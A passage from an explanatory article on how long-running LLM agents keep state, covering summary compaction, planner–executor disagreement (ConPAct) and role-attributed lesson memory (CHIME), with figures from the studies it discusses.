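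Pruning by source doesn't solve the problem either, because Min and Chen's method accepts the previous summary as a source. Once a false diagnosis passes the judge, the summary containing it can serve as its source at every later compaction. Reflexion's agents sometimes wrote notes that described the wrong object, but they could start again from a clean environment, which a planner in the middle of a run can't do.

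### What a useful state has to hold

If a summary repeats conclusions without their evidence, the planner cannot check them. The invented entries in this table show how a summary could keep the same information in a form the planner can correct.

| Type of entry | Hard to correct | Easier to correct |
|---|---|---|
| Verified fact | Lefferts costs $317 for two nights. | The search at step 72 returned $317 for Lefferts and gave no unit. |
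| Remaining work | The budget is done. | Find out whether $317 is per night; the budget depends on it. |
| Failed attempt | The tests fail because of the database. | The tests failed at step 40 with a connection error and passed at step 55. |

The entries that are easier to correct record where the information came from, and the last one also records when it was true. This makes them longer, which works against the purpose of compaction, but a step number adds only a few tokens. If the program keeps the full log outside the context, as HiAgent does, the planner can also use the step number to find the part it needs to retrieve.

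Current instructions vary in how much of this they ask for. CompactionRL's instructions ask for errors and how the agent handled them, along with exact commands, outputs and error messages where these matter. OpenClaw's five required headings cover decisions, open tasks, constraints, user requests and exact identifiers, but not failed attempts. An agent using these headings could easily lose the evidence that an approach had failed and try it again.

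Remaining work is the hardest part to handle. It is inferred, so it seldom has a source, and pruning removed between 35 and 72% of open tasks. But a planner on a long job still needs a list of what to do next. It seems safer to label these entries as plans the planner may revise than to mix them with facts. Hermes Agent, another open-source system, adds a notice to every summary telling the model to treat the summary as background, not as instructions. Min and Chen mention the notice but didn't test whether it works.

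### When the planner and executor disagree

If one model plans and another executes, they need to agree on the state of the world. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether they do in *Consistent Plan-Act for Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks*, using Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, and MiniGrid, a set of small grid worlds. At each handover, the planner and executor separately reported facts about the state, such as whether a path was blocked, in a fixed format, and a program compared their answers. Even two copies of Claude Opus 5 disagreed at 26.5% of handovers when they worked from screenshots, and at 9.6% when they received the state as text.

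At least one disagreement occurred in 85% of the failed runs analyzed, but this doesn't show that disagreements caused the failures. With a 26.5% chance of disagreement at each handover, a run with six independent handovers would contain at least one 84% of the time, whether or not it succeeded.

In a controlled test, Li, Zhang and colleagues kept the observation and subgoal fixed and varied the extra information given to the executor. When a subgoal was impossible, GPT-5.6 Sol returned control to the planner in 0.4% of cases without extra information and in 94.5% when it received the relevant facts about the state. Random facts in the same format made no difference. An executor with wrong information about the state can therefore keep trying an impossible step, and the planner may never receive a signal that its plan has failed.

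The method, ConPAct, pauses the run when the two reports conflict and shows both models the disputed items. The models discuss these items, look at the observation again and revise their reports or plans. With GPT-5.6 Sol as planner and the smaller GPT-5.6 Terra as executor, the success rate on MiniGrid rose from 38.6% to 54.4%. On OSWorld, a set of realistic desktop tasks, the gain over the better of two simpler methods was at most one percentage point.

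Agents can also agree on a state that is wrong. The agents in the travel run all agreed that the room cost $317, so a check for contradictions would have found nothing. In another setting with the same two models, supplying the true state raised success from 47.2% to 84.1%, a larger gain than discussion gave on MiniGrid.

### Lessons for the planner and lessons for the executor

Some systems also keep a shorter state across tasks, made up of lessons from past runs. An agent that stores a lesson has to decide which role should learn from it. If the lodging agent's mistake in the travel run were stored as a lesson for the planner, the planner might learn to choose cheaper trips. The useful lesson is to check whether a price is per night, and it should go to the agent that reads the prices.

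*CHIME* (Ye, Lan and colleagues, 2026) makes this decision before it stores anything. After each task, the model reviews the plan, the actions and the outcome, and attributes the result to planning, execution, both or neither. "Neither" covers outside causes and cases with too little evidence. Lessons then go into separate memories for planning and execution. Each lesson has a value v between −1 and 1 that affects how readily the agent retrieves it. After the lesson's next use, the value becomes

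(n · v + δ) / (n + 1),

where n is the number of earlier uses. The feedback δ is positive if the task succeeded and the model credits that role, negative if the model finds the lesson misleading, and otherwise zero. Its size is the model's confidence in the attribution. For example, a lesson with a value of 0.5 after three uses falls to (1.5 − 0.8) / 4 = 0.175 if the model is 80% confident that it was misleading.

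CHIME averaged 39.0% on new tasks from four benchmarks with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, compared with 35.3% for the best competing method. With Qwen3.5-Flash, it averaged 34.9%, but only 31.3% when Ye and colleagues put all the lessons into one shared memory. That is slightly below the 31.7% the agent scored with no memory. Mixing the two kinds of lesson seems to cancel their benefit, although the experiment can't show how many of the attributions were right.

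The same model that did the task also makes the attributions. Repeated attributions agreed in up to 97.9% of cases, but a model can repeat the same mistake consistently. Using a stronger model for this step raised performance by up to 3.1 points. A wrong attribution can do damage for longer than a wrong entry in a run's summary, because the agent may retrieve the resulting lesson on many later tasks. CHIME gives the lesson negative feedback only if the model later recognizes that it was misleading. Otherwise, a use that earns no credit only moves the lesson's value closer to zero.
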